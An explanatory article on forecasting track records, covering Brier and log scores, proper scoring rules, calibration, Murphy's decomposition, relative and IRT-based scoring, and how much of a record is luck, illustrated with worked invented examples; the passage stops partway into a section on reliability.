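# Track records of individual forecasters: how to score them, whether accuracy lasts, and whether popular opinions prove right

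## What a forecasting track record is

A forecasting track record is a list of a person's predictions, compared with what happened afterwards. Forecasting websites keep one for each member, and traders automatically get one in the form of a bank balance. Most people who predict things in public have none. For example, a reader of an online forum might see two confident users disagree about whether a new programming language will catch on. The reader can look up how old each account is and how many points it has, but not which user has been right more often.

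In December 2025 a user of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and start-up founders, asked for a browser extension that would put a score by every username, showing how well that person's opinions had matched what later happened. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) prompted the request. It describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a language model to grade comments from ten years earlier. The user wrote that some people's opinions are closer to reality than others', and that this is "not always correlated with upvotes".

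That remark was an impression, not a measurement. "Not always" is also a weak claim, since it would be true even if upvotes picked out the better forecaster nine times in ten. Whether upvotes track accuracy is still a reasonable question, and the replies raised several difficulties with answering it. One person asked what it means for a comment to be accurate, when "the sun will rise tomorrow" would come top of the list. Another had long wanted to rank the people who give stock tips online, and pointed out that the market settles those, whereas somebody has to decide what a loose comment predicted and whether it came true. Someone also worried that if a score appears beside each name, the sensible strategy may be to say only safe and boring things.

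People have since built such scores anyway. *The Ledger* (HN Predictions, 2026) collects forecasts from Hacker News threads going back to 2008, grades them against public sources and includes a leaderboard. In *The Prediction Archive*, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) describes a database of the same name that uses AI to grade and rank the predictions of named people, including Warren Buffett. Tabarrok was surprised to be the highest-ranked individual and told readers to treat the numbers with caution, partly because some of what the AI had marked as predictions looked more like comments on current events. The forum reader can now find scores for some people, but it is harder to say how much weight to give them.

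### What counts as a forecast

A forecast is a statement about an unknown outcome, with a stated or implied probability, that someone can check later. An example is "There is an 80% chance that US unemployment stays above 5% through November 2021." "The recovery will disappoint" is too vague to check reliably, because two people could agree on every economic figure for the following year and still disagree about whether the recovery had disappointed.

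Most of the work of making a statement checkable is done before anyone makes a prediction. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post probabilities on questions about the future, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. It suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. This question is much narrower and arguably less interesting, but people who read its terms should be able to agree, both beforehand and afterwards, on which outcomes satisfy them. Metaculus compares these terms to a legal contract.

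Resolution is the decision about whether the forecast event happened. The unemployment question above comes from Metaculus, and it resolved as No because the rate fell below 5% before the deadline. When reports conflict about what happened, Metaculus resolves the question as Ambiguous. When the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question no longer holds, it annuls the question. Metaculus doesn't score forecasts in either case, so they don't count toward anyone's record.

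Forum comments almost never state a deadline or a probability. Suppose somebody wrote in 2015, "I'd be surprised if this company lasts." The writer gave no deadline, and "surprised" could mean a 5% chance of survival or a 30% chance. If the company still exists ten years later, a grader who reads the comment as 5% will mark its writer down far more than one who reads it as 30%. The grader has to supply both the deadline and the probability, already knowing the outcome. Judging old statements with knowledge of what happened afterwards is called hindsight grading.

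### Accuracy, calibration, discrimination and skill

Accuracy is how close a person's forecasts came to what happened. Suppose Ana put the chance of Yes on the unemployment question at 80% and Ben put it at 40%. The answer was No, so Ben was more accurate, even though he was unsure and Ana had the better argument.

Accuracy over many forecasts has two parts, and a forecaster can be good at one and bad at the other. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match frequencies. Of all the things Ana calls 70% likely, about 70% should happen, and if only half of them do, Ana is overconfident. Discrimination is how well a person gives higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because wet and dry days get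 the same number. Someone who says 60% before every event that occurs and 40% before every event that does not has perfect discrimination but is badly calibrated, because the forecasts are far too cautious. An overconfident forecaster can learn to give less extreme probabilities, but no such adjustment helps someone who cannot tell the wet days from the dry.

None of this deals with the sunrise objection, that someone who forecasts only easy things will look accurate. Judging a person's ability therefore requires something to compare them with. In an invented example from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, a forecaster says each day for a year whether it will rain, and is right on 304 days out of 365, or 83%. It rained on only 105 days that year, so someone who said "no rain" every morning would have been right 260 times, or 71%. The forecaster improved on that by 12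 percentage points.

The "no rain" rule is an example of a baseline forecast, which is a forecast taken from a reasonable reference available at the time. The reference might be a base rate (how often such things usually happen), a market price or the average opinion of a crowd. Several people in the Hacker News exchange had a similar idea. One suggested weighting each prediction by how unlikely it had seemed when its author made it. Another said that a single comment that proves right against fifty on the other side deserves more notice than one that is right along with everybody else. It does, but a habit of dissent produces misses as well as hits, and a record that keeps only the memorable hits makes the forecaster look more accurate than they are.

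A person's skill is their lasting tendency to forecast better than others do. Ben might beat the baseline in 2025 through skill or through luck, and his score for the year would look the same either way. Persistence is the degree to which people who were accurate in one period are accurate in the next. It is high if the ten best forecasters of 2024 rank near the top again in 2025, and low if their 2025 ranks are spread across the whole table. Skill cannot be observed directly, so persistence is the main evidence of it.

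Much of this vocabulary developed in weather forecasting, where some of the words have other meanings. CAWCR defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, whether or not that accuracy lasts. Resolution is the ability to sort events into groups that turn out differently. Persistence is the forecast that tomorrow will be like today, a common baseline. Meteorologists use "reliability" for what political forecasters call calibration.

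In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) distinguished three things people might mean by "good". Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really believes, quality is the match between the forecast and what happened, and value is the benefit somebody gets from using it. Track records measure quality, which can be high when consistency or value is low, and the reverse. A commentator who privately thinks 60% but writes "certain" to get attention fails on consistency, and will be scored on "certain" rather than on 60%. CAWCR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. It also describes the opposite case, in which a computer model correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. That forecast would do poorly on most standard scores,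 but it would have been useful to someone deciding whether to warn the public.

### Popular comments, popular people and crowd forecasts

Popularity is approval or attention, and both comments and people can be popular. A comment with 200 upvotes and an account with 50,000 followers are popular in different senses, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

Upvotes on comments are hard to interpret because people cast them for different reasons. Hacker News' *FAQ* tells users to vote for a story because they personally find it intellectually interesting, which is different from thinking it correct. Paul Graham, who founded the site, also once said that it was fine to use the arrows to express agreement. An upvote may therefore mean "interesting", "I agree", "well put" or "that made me laugh", and the total combines them all. *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and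 agree/disagree*, a comment about LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and AI, argues that many people upvote only what they agree with, which gives arguments for existing conclusions a strong advantage. This is one person's view, with no count behind it. LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum have since given comments a second vote, for agreement alone, which does not affect the writer's points.

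Hacker News ranks comments by dividing their points by a power of their age, so a comment gets most of its readers, and presumably most of its votes, while it is new and nobody knows how its forecast will turn out. Upvotes on a prediction therefore reflect how plausible or appealing it looks in advance. They could still favour predictions that come true, if voters are good at telling which ones will.

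Popularity accumulates differently. On Hacker News, a user's karma is roughly all the upvotes received minus all the downvotes, so it grows with output: a thousand comments at three points each bring more karma than twenty comments at a hundred. Follower counts and media appearances depend on other things, such as a job title, a sense of humour or having joined early. One participant in the December exchange had a more personal measure, a Reddit add-on that counts how often its owner has upvoted each other user, so that +40 beside a name marks somebody whose "takes" the owner has liked before. Another participant pointed out that the tally is only as reliable as the votes behind it, since "You could have both been wrong."

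A crowd forecast is the average or median of many people's forecasts on one question. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The people in the crowd do not judge one another's comments, and Metaculus stresses that it asks them for predictions, whereas an opinion poll asks for preferences. Suppose a hundred readers each privately give a company merger about a 30% chance. Someone writes a sharp, funny comment saying that the merger is certain to go through, and forty of the hundred upvote it. The crowd forecast is still 30%. A dull comment that puts the chance at "maybe 30%, like last time" could get only two points, although every reader believes it. Results about the accuracy of crowd forecasts, good or bad, therefore do not necessarily apply to upvotes, because an average includes the beliefs of people who never vote, while a vote total counts only those who liked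 a statement enough to click.

### Does accuracy last, and does popularity follow it?

The forum reader with two quarrelling users needs to know whether people who were accurate in the past tend to stay accurate. If they don't, a score beside a username describes only past accuracy and has no bearing on the present quarrel. Metaculus tells newcomers that prediction is "a talent that persists over time", and anyone who uses a leaderboard to predict future accuracy is assuming the same. The reader also needs to know whether upvotes, followers and fame already go to the people who turn out to be right. If they do, the points on display would be enough and nobody would need the extension.

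Answering either question leaves the other open. Skill could last and still go unrewarded, as with a careful user who is right year after year in hedged, colourless comments that nobody upvotes. The Hacker News user had this situation in mind, and a score would add most here. Accuracy could just as easily be rewarded without lasting. Somebody might call a market crash, gain 100,000 followers for it, and do no better than average from then on. Their popularity followed accuracy in a sense, but it is useless as a guide to their later forecasts. A fair test has to compare a person's popularity at the time of the forecast with what happened later.

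The same user also proposed grading people on the accuracy of the comments they upvote, then giving the votes of the better judges more weight in the ranking. Only the site itself could do this, since votes there are private. This proposal depends on more assumptions than the first, because it would help only if some voters were better than others at spotting correct comments and stayed better over time.

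Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Graded comment archives preserve what people wrote when they did not expect to be scored. In forecasting tournaments, the same people give explicit probabilities on fixed questions over successive seasons, so researchers can compare their accuracy from one season to the next. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) does this for forecasters with at least five scored questions in the earlier season. Trading records show profits and losses with money at stake. Studies of public figures compare pundits' accuracy with their prominence, and voting data and experiments show which comments readers reward.

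## How to score one person's forecasts

Comparing a forecaster's accuracy from one year to the next, or with their upvotes, requires turning their forecasts into a number. An invented example with four people shows how the usual scores work and where they mislead. Ana and Ben forecast the same four events. Cy forecasts four near-certain events, and Dee forecasts four that most people think unlikely. Each event also has a crowd forecast.

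| | Stated probability, each event | Crowd forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 75% | 3 of 4 |
| Ben | 70% | 75% | 3 of 4 |
| Cy | 99% | 99% | 4 of 4 |
| Dee | 60% | 20% | 2 of 4 |

### Brier scores and log scores

The most common score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, blamed half a century of argument about how to check forecasts partly on the lack of an agreed scale of goodness. The Brier score takes the gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts:

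Brier score = average of (f − o)²

A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Ana has three squared gaps of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and one of (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which average 0.21. Ben has three of 0.09 and one of 0.49, which average 0.19. Ana was closer on three of the four events but still scored slightly worse, because squaring gives extra weight to large misses. The crowd scores 0.1875. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 whatever happens.

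Many published studies report scores twice as large because they add up the squared gaps for every possible answer. A yes/no question then counts the same error once for Yes and once for No, so the scale runs from 0 to 2. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) uses this version, which also works for questions with more than two possible answers. Ana's 0.21 becomes 0.42 on this scale. Readers need to check the scales before comparing two forecasters, because 0.3 on the 0-to-2 scale is only 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is better than a 0.2 on that scale.

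The main alternative is the logarithmic (log) score, the natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to what actually happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for anything else, so higher is better. Ana averages −0.65 and Ben −0.57, so Ben again scores better. The two scoring methods differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If Ana had said 99% instead of 90%, her Brier score would have gone from 0.21 to 0.245, but her log score would have dropped from −0.65 to −1.16. If she had said 100%, her Brier score would have been 0.25 and her log score minus infinity, which no later success could have raised. Metaculus avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

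According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), a survey of the mathematics, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score. Metaculus prefers the log score because it aims partly to forecast rare, consequential events, and the log score is more sensitive to differences among probabilities below 10% or above 90%. If an event happens after one person put it at 1% and another at 0.1%, their squared errors are nearly the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. This sensitivity is useful to an insurer but can be a problem when judging an ordinary commentator, because one overconfident forecast may outweigh a year of sensible ones.

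### Why these scores reward honest probabilities

Squares and logarithms are needed because a simple average of the gaps can reward people for misstating probabilities. Ana's average gap is 0.30 and Ben's is 0.40, so Ana would win, but someone who had said 100% on all four events would have beaten them both with 0.25. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows the same fault with a die. The chance of rolling a six is about 17%, but if the score is the probability given to the correct outcome, a person can expect a higher score by falsely saying 5% (0.80) than by saying 17% (0.72).

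A scoring rule is proper if nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability other than the one they believe. It is strictly proper, in the definition that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, if the honest forecast is the only one that does best. For the Brier score this takes a few lines to prove. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is p but states q. With probability p the event happens and the squared gap is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the squared gap is q². The expected score is therefore

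p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which depends only on how uncertain the event is. The other term is the squared difference between the probability they state and the one they believe, so it is smallest, at 0, when q = p. If Ben believes 70% and says so, his expected score is 0.21. Saying 90% to sound decisive would raise it to 0.25.

The log score passes the same test. The expected score is p ln(q) + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q). The slope is zero only at q = p, where the expected score is highest. The average gap fails the test, and proving this is an exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes. The gap's expected value is p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q, so the best expected score always comes from forecasting 0% or 100%, even when the honest probability is in between.

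The proof covers people who want the best average score. Someone who wants to finish first on a leaderboard can improve their chances by overstating their confidence. Suppose each of Ana's four events had a true chance of 75%, the events were independent, and ninety-nine other people honestly said 75%. Ana's 90% gives her a worse expected score than theirs, but there is about a 32% chance that all four events happen and she finishes first. A leaderboard over a few questions will therefore tend to have overconfident people at the top, even when it uses a proper score.

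### Calibration tables and Murphy's decomposition

A Brier score of 0.21 does not tell Ana what she is doing wrong. A calibration table helps with this by sorting forecasts by stated probability and showing how often the events in each row happened. Her four forecasts make one row, in which she said 90% and 75% happened. That looks like overconfidence, but somebody whose 90% forecasts come true exactly 90% of the time would still have at least one miss in four on about a third of occasions. Suppose that Ana carries on until she has 100 forecasts:

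| Ana said | Forecasts | Happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 30% | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

Events she calls unlikely happen more often than she predicts, and events she calls likely happen less often, so her probabilities are too extreme. But the share of events that happen rises from each row to the next, so she can tell likelier events from less likely ones.

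In 1973 Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into parts that measure these things. On the 0 to 1 scale,

Brier score = outcome uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Outcome uncertainty is d(1 − d), where d is the share of all the events that happened. It is largest when half of them happened. Miscalibration is the squared gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened in each row, averaged over the forecasts. Discrimination is the squared gap between each row's share and d, averaged the same way. It is subtracted because more of it is better. Of Ana's 100 events, 45 happened, so outcome uncertainty is 0.2475. Her miscalibration is 0.0100 and her discrimination is 0.0435, so her score is 0.2475 + 0.0100 − 0.0435 = 0.214, which matches the average of her scores on the individual forecasts. If she had said 75% whenever she said 90%, and corrected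 the other rows in the same way, she would have scored 0.204.

In the original example, each person gives the same probability every time, so discrimination is zero. Ana's Brier score of 0.21 is made up of 0.1875 of outcome uncertainty and 0.0225 of miscalibration. Ben's 0.19 has the same outcome uncertainty but only 0.0025 of miscalibration. Dee has the worst score of the four, 0.26, but 0.25 of it is outcome uncertainty, because half of her events happened. Cy's events all happened, so Cy's score includes no outcome uncertainty, and most of the difference between Cy and Dee comes from the questions they answered.

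The decomposition works best on repeated questions of one kind, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe several difficulties with applying it to other questions. Someone who uses odd values like 83% and 86% must first round them into groups. The components are also biased estimates of what a very long record would show. And the discrimination term measures only whether events happen at different rates in different groups, so a person who said 0% before every event that happened and 100% before every event that did not would get a perfect discrimination score despite terrible miscalibration.

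Mixed questions cause a more awkward problem because the choice of which answer to call Yes is often arbitrary. "Will the minister resign by June?" is nearly the same question as "Will the minister still be in office in June?" with Yes and No swapped. Suppose someone rewrites the one question Ana got wrong so that Yes means the event does not happen. Her 90% becomes 10%, and all four answers are now Yes. Her Brier score is still 0.21, but outcome uncertainty falls from 0.1875 to 0 and miscalibration rises from 0.0225 to 0.21. Merkle and Hartman repeat the calculation for the different ways of grouping the answers and average the results. A website that shows a single split for a mixed set of questions should at least say how it chose which answer to call Yes.

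### Correcting for unequal questions

The simplest way to correct for the difference between Cy's questions and Dee's is to subtract each person's Brier score from a baseline's score on the same questions. This relative score is positive when the person did better than the baseline.

| | Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.21 | 0.1875 | −0.0225 |
| Ben | 0.19 | 0.1875 | −0.0025 |
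| Cy | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| Dee | 0.26 | 0.34 | +0.08 |

Dee now has the best score instead of the worst. She said 60% when the crowd said 20%, and half of the events happened, so her forecasts were closer to the truth. Cy's forecasts were almost perfect but added nothing to the crowd's. Scoring against the crowd answers the sunrise objection from the Hacker News exchange, but it also gave Cy no chance to show any ability, because nobody can beat a crowd by more than the crowd's own Brier score, which was 0.0001 on Cy's questions.

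The choice of baseline matters too. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes a version called delta Brier, which compares each forecast with the consensus at the same moment. Metaculus' Peer score instead takes the average difference between a person's log score and everybody else's. Beating the other people on average is easier than beating their combined forecast. Suppose Ana and Ben were the whole crowd. Their Brier scores average 0.20, so Ben's 0.19 is better than average. But the average of their forecasts is 80%, which also scores 0.19, so Ben only ties with the crowd forecast. Metaculus notes that its own crowd forecast has a positive Peer score for this reason.

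Tournament researchers often use standardized Brier scores instead. For each question, they take the person's score, subtract the average score of everyone who answered, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. If the average is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.10, a person who scored 0.20 gets −1, one standard deviation better than average. This stops a few questions with wildly varying scores from deciding the ranking. On questions with near-certain answers, though, it can turn the trivial difference between forecasts of 97% and 99% into a large one. It also compares a person only with those who answered the same question, who may be unusually good or bad forecasters.

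Scores also depend on which questions people choose to answer. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) uses data from a tournament in which forecasters picked their own questions, and about two-thirds of the possible pairings of person and question had no forecast. Bo and colleagues think it safe to assume that people favour subjects they know and events that look easy, which makes them seem better than they are. Comparing people only on the questions they all answered would be fair, but it would waste data and is sometimes impossible. For example, a financial analyst who covers car makers and another who covers telecoms may have no questions in common.

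### Hierarchical models and item response theory

A hierarchical model makes these adjustments all at once. Himmelstein and colleagues used one that treats the accuracy of each forecast as the sum of an overall average, separate effects for the person, the question, and the time left until the answer was known, and random error. The effect for the person is an estimate of how much better they did than an ordinary forecaster would have done on those questions at those times. The model pulls this estimate toward the group average when the person has made few forecasts, which is called shrinkage.

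Item response theory (IRT) goes one step further and lets some questions count for more than others. Psychologists developed it for school tests, where two students may sit different papers. A common version gives each question a difficulty b and a power a to separate good from bad forecasters, and gives each person an ability θ. The chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If a question has difficulty 0.5 and separating power 2, a forecaster of ability 1 has a 73% chance of getting it right and one of ability 0 has a 27% chance. If its separating power is only 0.3, the chances are 54% and 46%, so a right answer is very weak evidence of ability. The model estimates difficulty, separating power and ability together from everyone's answers. Psychologists call the separating power, *a*, the question's "discrimination", which is different from a person's discrimination in Murphy's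 formula.

Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues adapted the item response theory (IRT) model to probability forecasts in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*. They took the probability each person gave to what happened, converted it to a scale with no upper or lower limit, and allowed for questions getting easier as their deadlines approached. Their data came from 241 members of the Good Judgment Project, the winning team in a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, who had answered nearly all of 133 yes/no questions. To test the method on newcomers, they estimated the ability of a small group from only ten forecasts each, then again from 66 new ones. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings), against 0.59 for standardized Brier scores and 0.48 for ordinary ones. The test compared each measure with a later version of itself, so it shows that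 the IRT estimate is the most stable of the three, but a stable measure can still be consistently wrong about who is more accurate.

That is a reasonable worry here, because the model is not a proper scoring rule. The stretched scale puts 50% at 0, 90% at 1.28 and 10% at −1.28. If all four questions count equally, Ana averages 0.64 on it and Ben only 0.26, so Ana comes out ahead. Someone who had said 99% every time would average 1.16 and beat them both. Merkle and colleagues noticed that the person with the highest estimated ability in their data often gave extreme forecasts, while the person with the best Brier score avoided extreme errors. They found this appealing, since the model gives higher estimates to people who take risks and turn out right. This tendency did no harm in a tournament where the forecasters were trying to improve their Brier scores. If a website published these ability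 estimates, however, its users would soon learn to exaggerate. Himmelstein and colleagues' hierarchical model uses the same stretched scale and has the same weakness.

Bo and colleagues built their model on the Brier score instead. A person's estimated ability depends on a weighted sum of their Brier scores, with the most weight on questions that best separate good forecasters from bad. The weights are very unequal, because the estimated separating power ranged from 0.04 to 10.43 across 157 questions. The model failed to reproduce the pattern of answers for 13 of the 32 events in which something changed, compared with 7 of the 120 in which nothing changed. The badly fitting questions had low separating power, so a person like Dee, whose main merit is seeing changes that others miss, could get little credit for it.

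IRT can compare people who answered different questions, but only if other people's answers link the two sets. Nobody in the example answered both Cy's questions and Dee's. If some members of the crowd answered all eight, the model can use their forecasts to estimate how much harder Dee's were. Without that overlap, it can't distinguish hard questions from weak forecasters. It also usually assumes one general ability, although someone may be good at forecasting elections and bad at forecasting software. For a single person's public record, the relative score seems better where a crowd forecast or market price exists, because readers can check the arithmetic. IRT models are more useful to researchers with thousands of forecasts and many gaps.

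### Timing, updates and missing forecasts

Forecasting generally gets easier as the answer approaches, because possibilities are eliminated, as when teams drop out of a baseball championship, or because news accumulates. Himmelstein and colleagues found that on questions open for at least twelve weeks, average accuracy rose steadily until the end. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* therefore defines a good forecast as one that is accurate and earlier than other good forecasts. Predicting an industry's annual sales to within 1% a year ahead deserves more credit than doing so five days before the figure is published.

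Suppose that Ana and Ben both forecast another question, open for ten days, and that the answer turns out to be Yes:

| Days | Crowd | Ben | Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 60% | 70% | no forecast |
| 7–8 | 80% | 90% | no forecast |
| 9–10 | 95% | 90% | 90% |

Tournaments commonly compute a Brier score for each day, carrying the last forecast forward until the person changes it, and then average the daily scores. Ben gets 0.09 for six days and 0.01 for four, an average of 0.058. Under Good Judgment Open's rule, the days before a person's first forecast do not count, so Ana gets 0.01 and beats Ben easily because she waited. Compared with the crowd on the same days, Ben has a relative score of about +0.047 and Ana has −0.0075.

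The tournament that Merkle and Hartman describe averaged the daily scores within each question, then averaged across questions, so that each question counted equally. If the organisers had pooled all the days, a question open for six months would have counted about 26 times as much as one open for a week.

A score needs a rule for days when a person had no forecast, and each rule creates different incentives. Leaving those days out favors people who start late, as it did Ana. Metaculus counts them as 0 on scores where 0 means doing only as well as chance or the other forecasters, so people who expect to do better have a reason to start early. People can also score well without knowing anything about a question by copying the crowd. To prevent this, Metaculus hides the crowd forecast at the start of many tournament questions, and it can give that period extra weight.

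Forecasters could inflate their scores on questions that can end early if scoring stopped as soon as the answer was known. For example, "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the deadline. A forecaster could start near 100% and lower the forecast later. If a landing came early, only the confident days would count, and if none came, those days would be a small part of an average over several years. Metaculus instead averages over the whole period up to the original closing date and scores the days after an early answer as 0, so people there sometimes get a small score for being right.

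Daily averages also partly measure how diligently people update their forecasts. Someone who makes a sensible forecast in January and never returns will score worse by June than an equally good judge who checks the news every week. That may be right for a site whose readers want current probabilities, but it is less suitable for a columnist or forum user who made one prediction and moved on. If they gave a probability, it is fairer to compare it with the crowd or market forecast from the same day.

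### What a fair profile displays

A single number beside a username hides most of what a reader needs. Continuing with Ana's 100 forecasts and inventing a crowd to compare her with, her profile might look like this:

| Item | Ana |
|---|---|
| Resolved forecasts | 100, with 18 more still open |
| Relative score | +0.012 |
| Uncertainty range | −0.008 to +0.032 |
| Economics, 70 forecasts | +0.03 |
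| Technology, 30 forecasts | −0.03 |
| Calibration | Full table; too extreme at both ends |

The number of resolved forecasts comes first because the rest of the profile depends on it. Showing the open forecasts also helps, since a record could look good only because the predictions that will fail haven't reached their deadlines. The profile should include the baseline and the time of the comparison, because Ana might beat a base rate and still lose to a market price.

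Readers can use the calibration table to adjust Ana's forecasts. When she says 90%, they might assume something nearer 75%. The scores by subject are also useful. Her overall score is slightly positive, but someone who reads her for her views on programming languages would have done better so far to follow the crowd. The technology score is less certain than the overall one because it is based on only 30 forecasts.

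The uncertainty range depends on how much her relative score varies from question to question. If the standard deviation is 0.10, dividing it by the square root of 100 gives a standard error of 0.01. The range in the table extends two standard errors on either side of +0.012. It includes zero, so Ana may be no better than the crowd. This calculation treats the questions as independent, but ten forecasts about the same election carry much less information than ten about unrelated things. A careful profile would group related questions and widen the range.

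Dee's profile would need the warning more. Her relative score of +0.08 is the average of two questions on which she beat the crowd by 0.48 and two on which she lost to it by 0.32. If one fewer of the four events had happened, her score would have been −0.12.

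## How much of a record is luck

Dee's score depended heavily on a single event, although her ability did not. Psychologists have this problem with exam results, and describe it as

observed score = true score + error

A person's true score is the average they would get if they could repeat the test endlessly. The error is the gap between that average and their actual result. For a forecaster, the true score is skill and most of the error is luck in how events turned out. The term "true score" is a little misleading, though. Revelle and Condon (2014) warn in *Reliability*, a survey of the theory, that the true score includes any systematic bias, because repeating a biased test doesn't remove the bias. If a grader reads confident comments generously, confident writers will look skilled however many comments the grader scores.

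### How far luck can move a score

The simplest record is a hit rate on calls that could easily go either way. For someone with no skill, the standard error of the hit rate over n calls is √(0.25/n). With 25 calls that is 10 percentage points, so a guesser will usually land within about 20 points of 50%. With 400 calls the margin is about 5 points. A 60% hit rate could therefore be luck over 25 calls, but almost certainly isn't over 400. A forum user who makes ten checkable predictions a year would need forty years to reach 400.

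Probabilities carry more information than yes-or-no calls, but luck still outweighs the difference between good and mediocre forecasters until they have answered many questions. Suppose every event in a contest has a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster says 50% and gets a Brier score of 0.25 every time. Someone who says 60% gets 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, which averages 0.26. Being ten points off worsens this person's average score by 0.01, while luck moves their score on any one question by 0.10 in either direction. MacKay (2025) calculates in *Who has the best probabilities?* that the worse forecaster would beat the perfect one about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400.

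Nobody knows the true probabilities, so real forecasters can only be compared with each other. MacKay shows that if two people's probabilities typically differ by δ, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over N questions is at most δ/√N. With a typical difference of 10 percentage points and 100 questions, this is at most 0.01. Luck becomes an implausible explanation once their scores differ by more than about 0.02.

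Few contests produce gaps that large. The mathematics department at York, where MacKay works, runs prediction tournaments for the football World Cup and European Championship. MacKay won the first one, in 2010, by 0.002 over 64 matches. The runner-up had simply submitted probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that the winner was probably lucky, and that the rankings of the top 15 to 20 people were accurate only to within three to five places either way.

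A simulation by a Metaculus employee, *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, gives similar results for the log score. Over 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one about 24% of the time. With 100 questions, a standard significance test detected a fairly large difference in ability less than half the time. One reader asked whether a difference that can't be detected over 100 questions matters, and the author replied that being consistently ten points off does. The answer depends on how the record is used. Someone choosing between two otherwise similar forecasters should pick the one with the better score, who is more likely to be the better forecaster, but claiming that one of them *is* better requires much stronger evidence.

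### Winners of large contests

These odds apply to people chosen in advance. They don't apply to someone who became interesting only because they came out on top.

Suppose 1,000 people each guess ten coin flips. The chance of getting nine or more right is 11 in 1,024, so about 11 people will do it, and there is about a 62% chance that somebody gets all ten. On a forum, other users would dig up and admire these people's old comments, even though the same people will average five right on the next ten flips.

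A real forum presumably has some skilled people in it. If 100 of the 1,000 are right 70% of the time and the other 900 are guessing, about 15 skilled people and 10 guessers will get at least nine of ten predictions right. About 60% of these high scorers are skilled, compared with 10% of the forum, so selecting them helps. But they will be right only about 62% of the time on their next ten predictions. Researchers who look for skilled traders also have to work out how many winning streaks luck alone would produce.

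The winner of a forecasting contest may not even be among the best few forecasters in it. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated a contest with 300 people and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged evenly from 5% to 95%. The most accurate contestant knew these probabilities exactly. The others were off by steadily larger amounts, up to 30 percentage points for the worst, and each erred upward or downward at random on every question. In head-to-head comparisons, the better forecaster usually won. For example, someone who was off by 10 points beat someone who was off by 15 about 78% of the time. But the winner of the whole contest was most often around the 100th most accurate person, and the most accurate person never won.

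This happens because the best contestants all give nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score, almost as if only one of them had entered. Contestants further down do worse on average, but each is wrong in a different way, and a few will happen to be wrong in the direction of what actually occurred. Aldous illustrates this with 100 events that each have a true probability of 50%, adding up the squared gaps instead of averaging them:

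| Forecast on each question | Expected total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 40% or 60%, at random | 26 | 0.98 |
| 30% or 70%, at random | 29 | 1.83 |

With 300 contestants, some will do about three standard deviations better than expected. Aldous therefore expects a winning total of around 23, where lower is better, even though a perfect forecaster can never get below 25. All the contestants in this model state their honest, slightly wrong beliefs rather than exaggerating to win.

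The paradox depends on having several contestants who are very close to the true probabilities. When Aldous raised everyone's errors by 5, 10 and then 15 points, the most accurate people soon became the most likely winners again, though they won less often than one might guess. The model also treats people's errors as independent, which Aldous considers a serious weakness. People who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction, so weaker forecasters in a real contest probably have fewer ways to benefit from lucky errors. Even in the most extreme version, the typical winner ranked around 100th out of 300 in ability, well above the middle, so coming first is decent evidence that someone is better than average but weak evidence that they are the best.

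### Reliability and regression to the mean

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences:

reliability = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of error)

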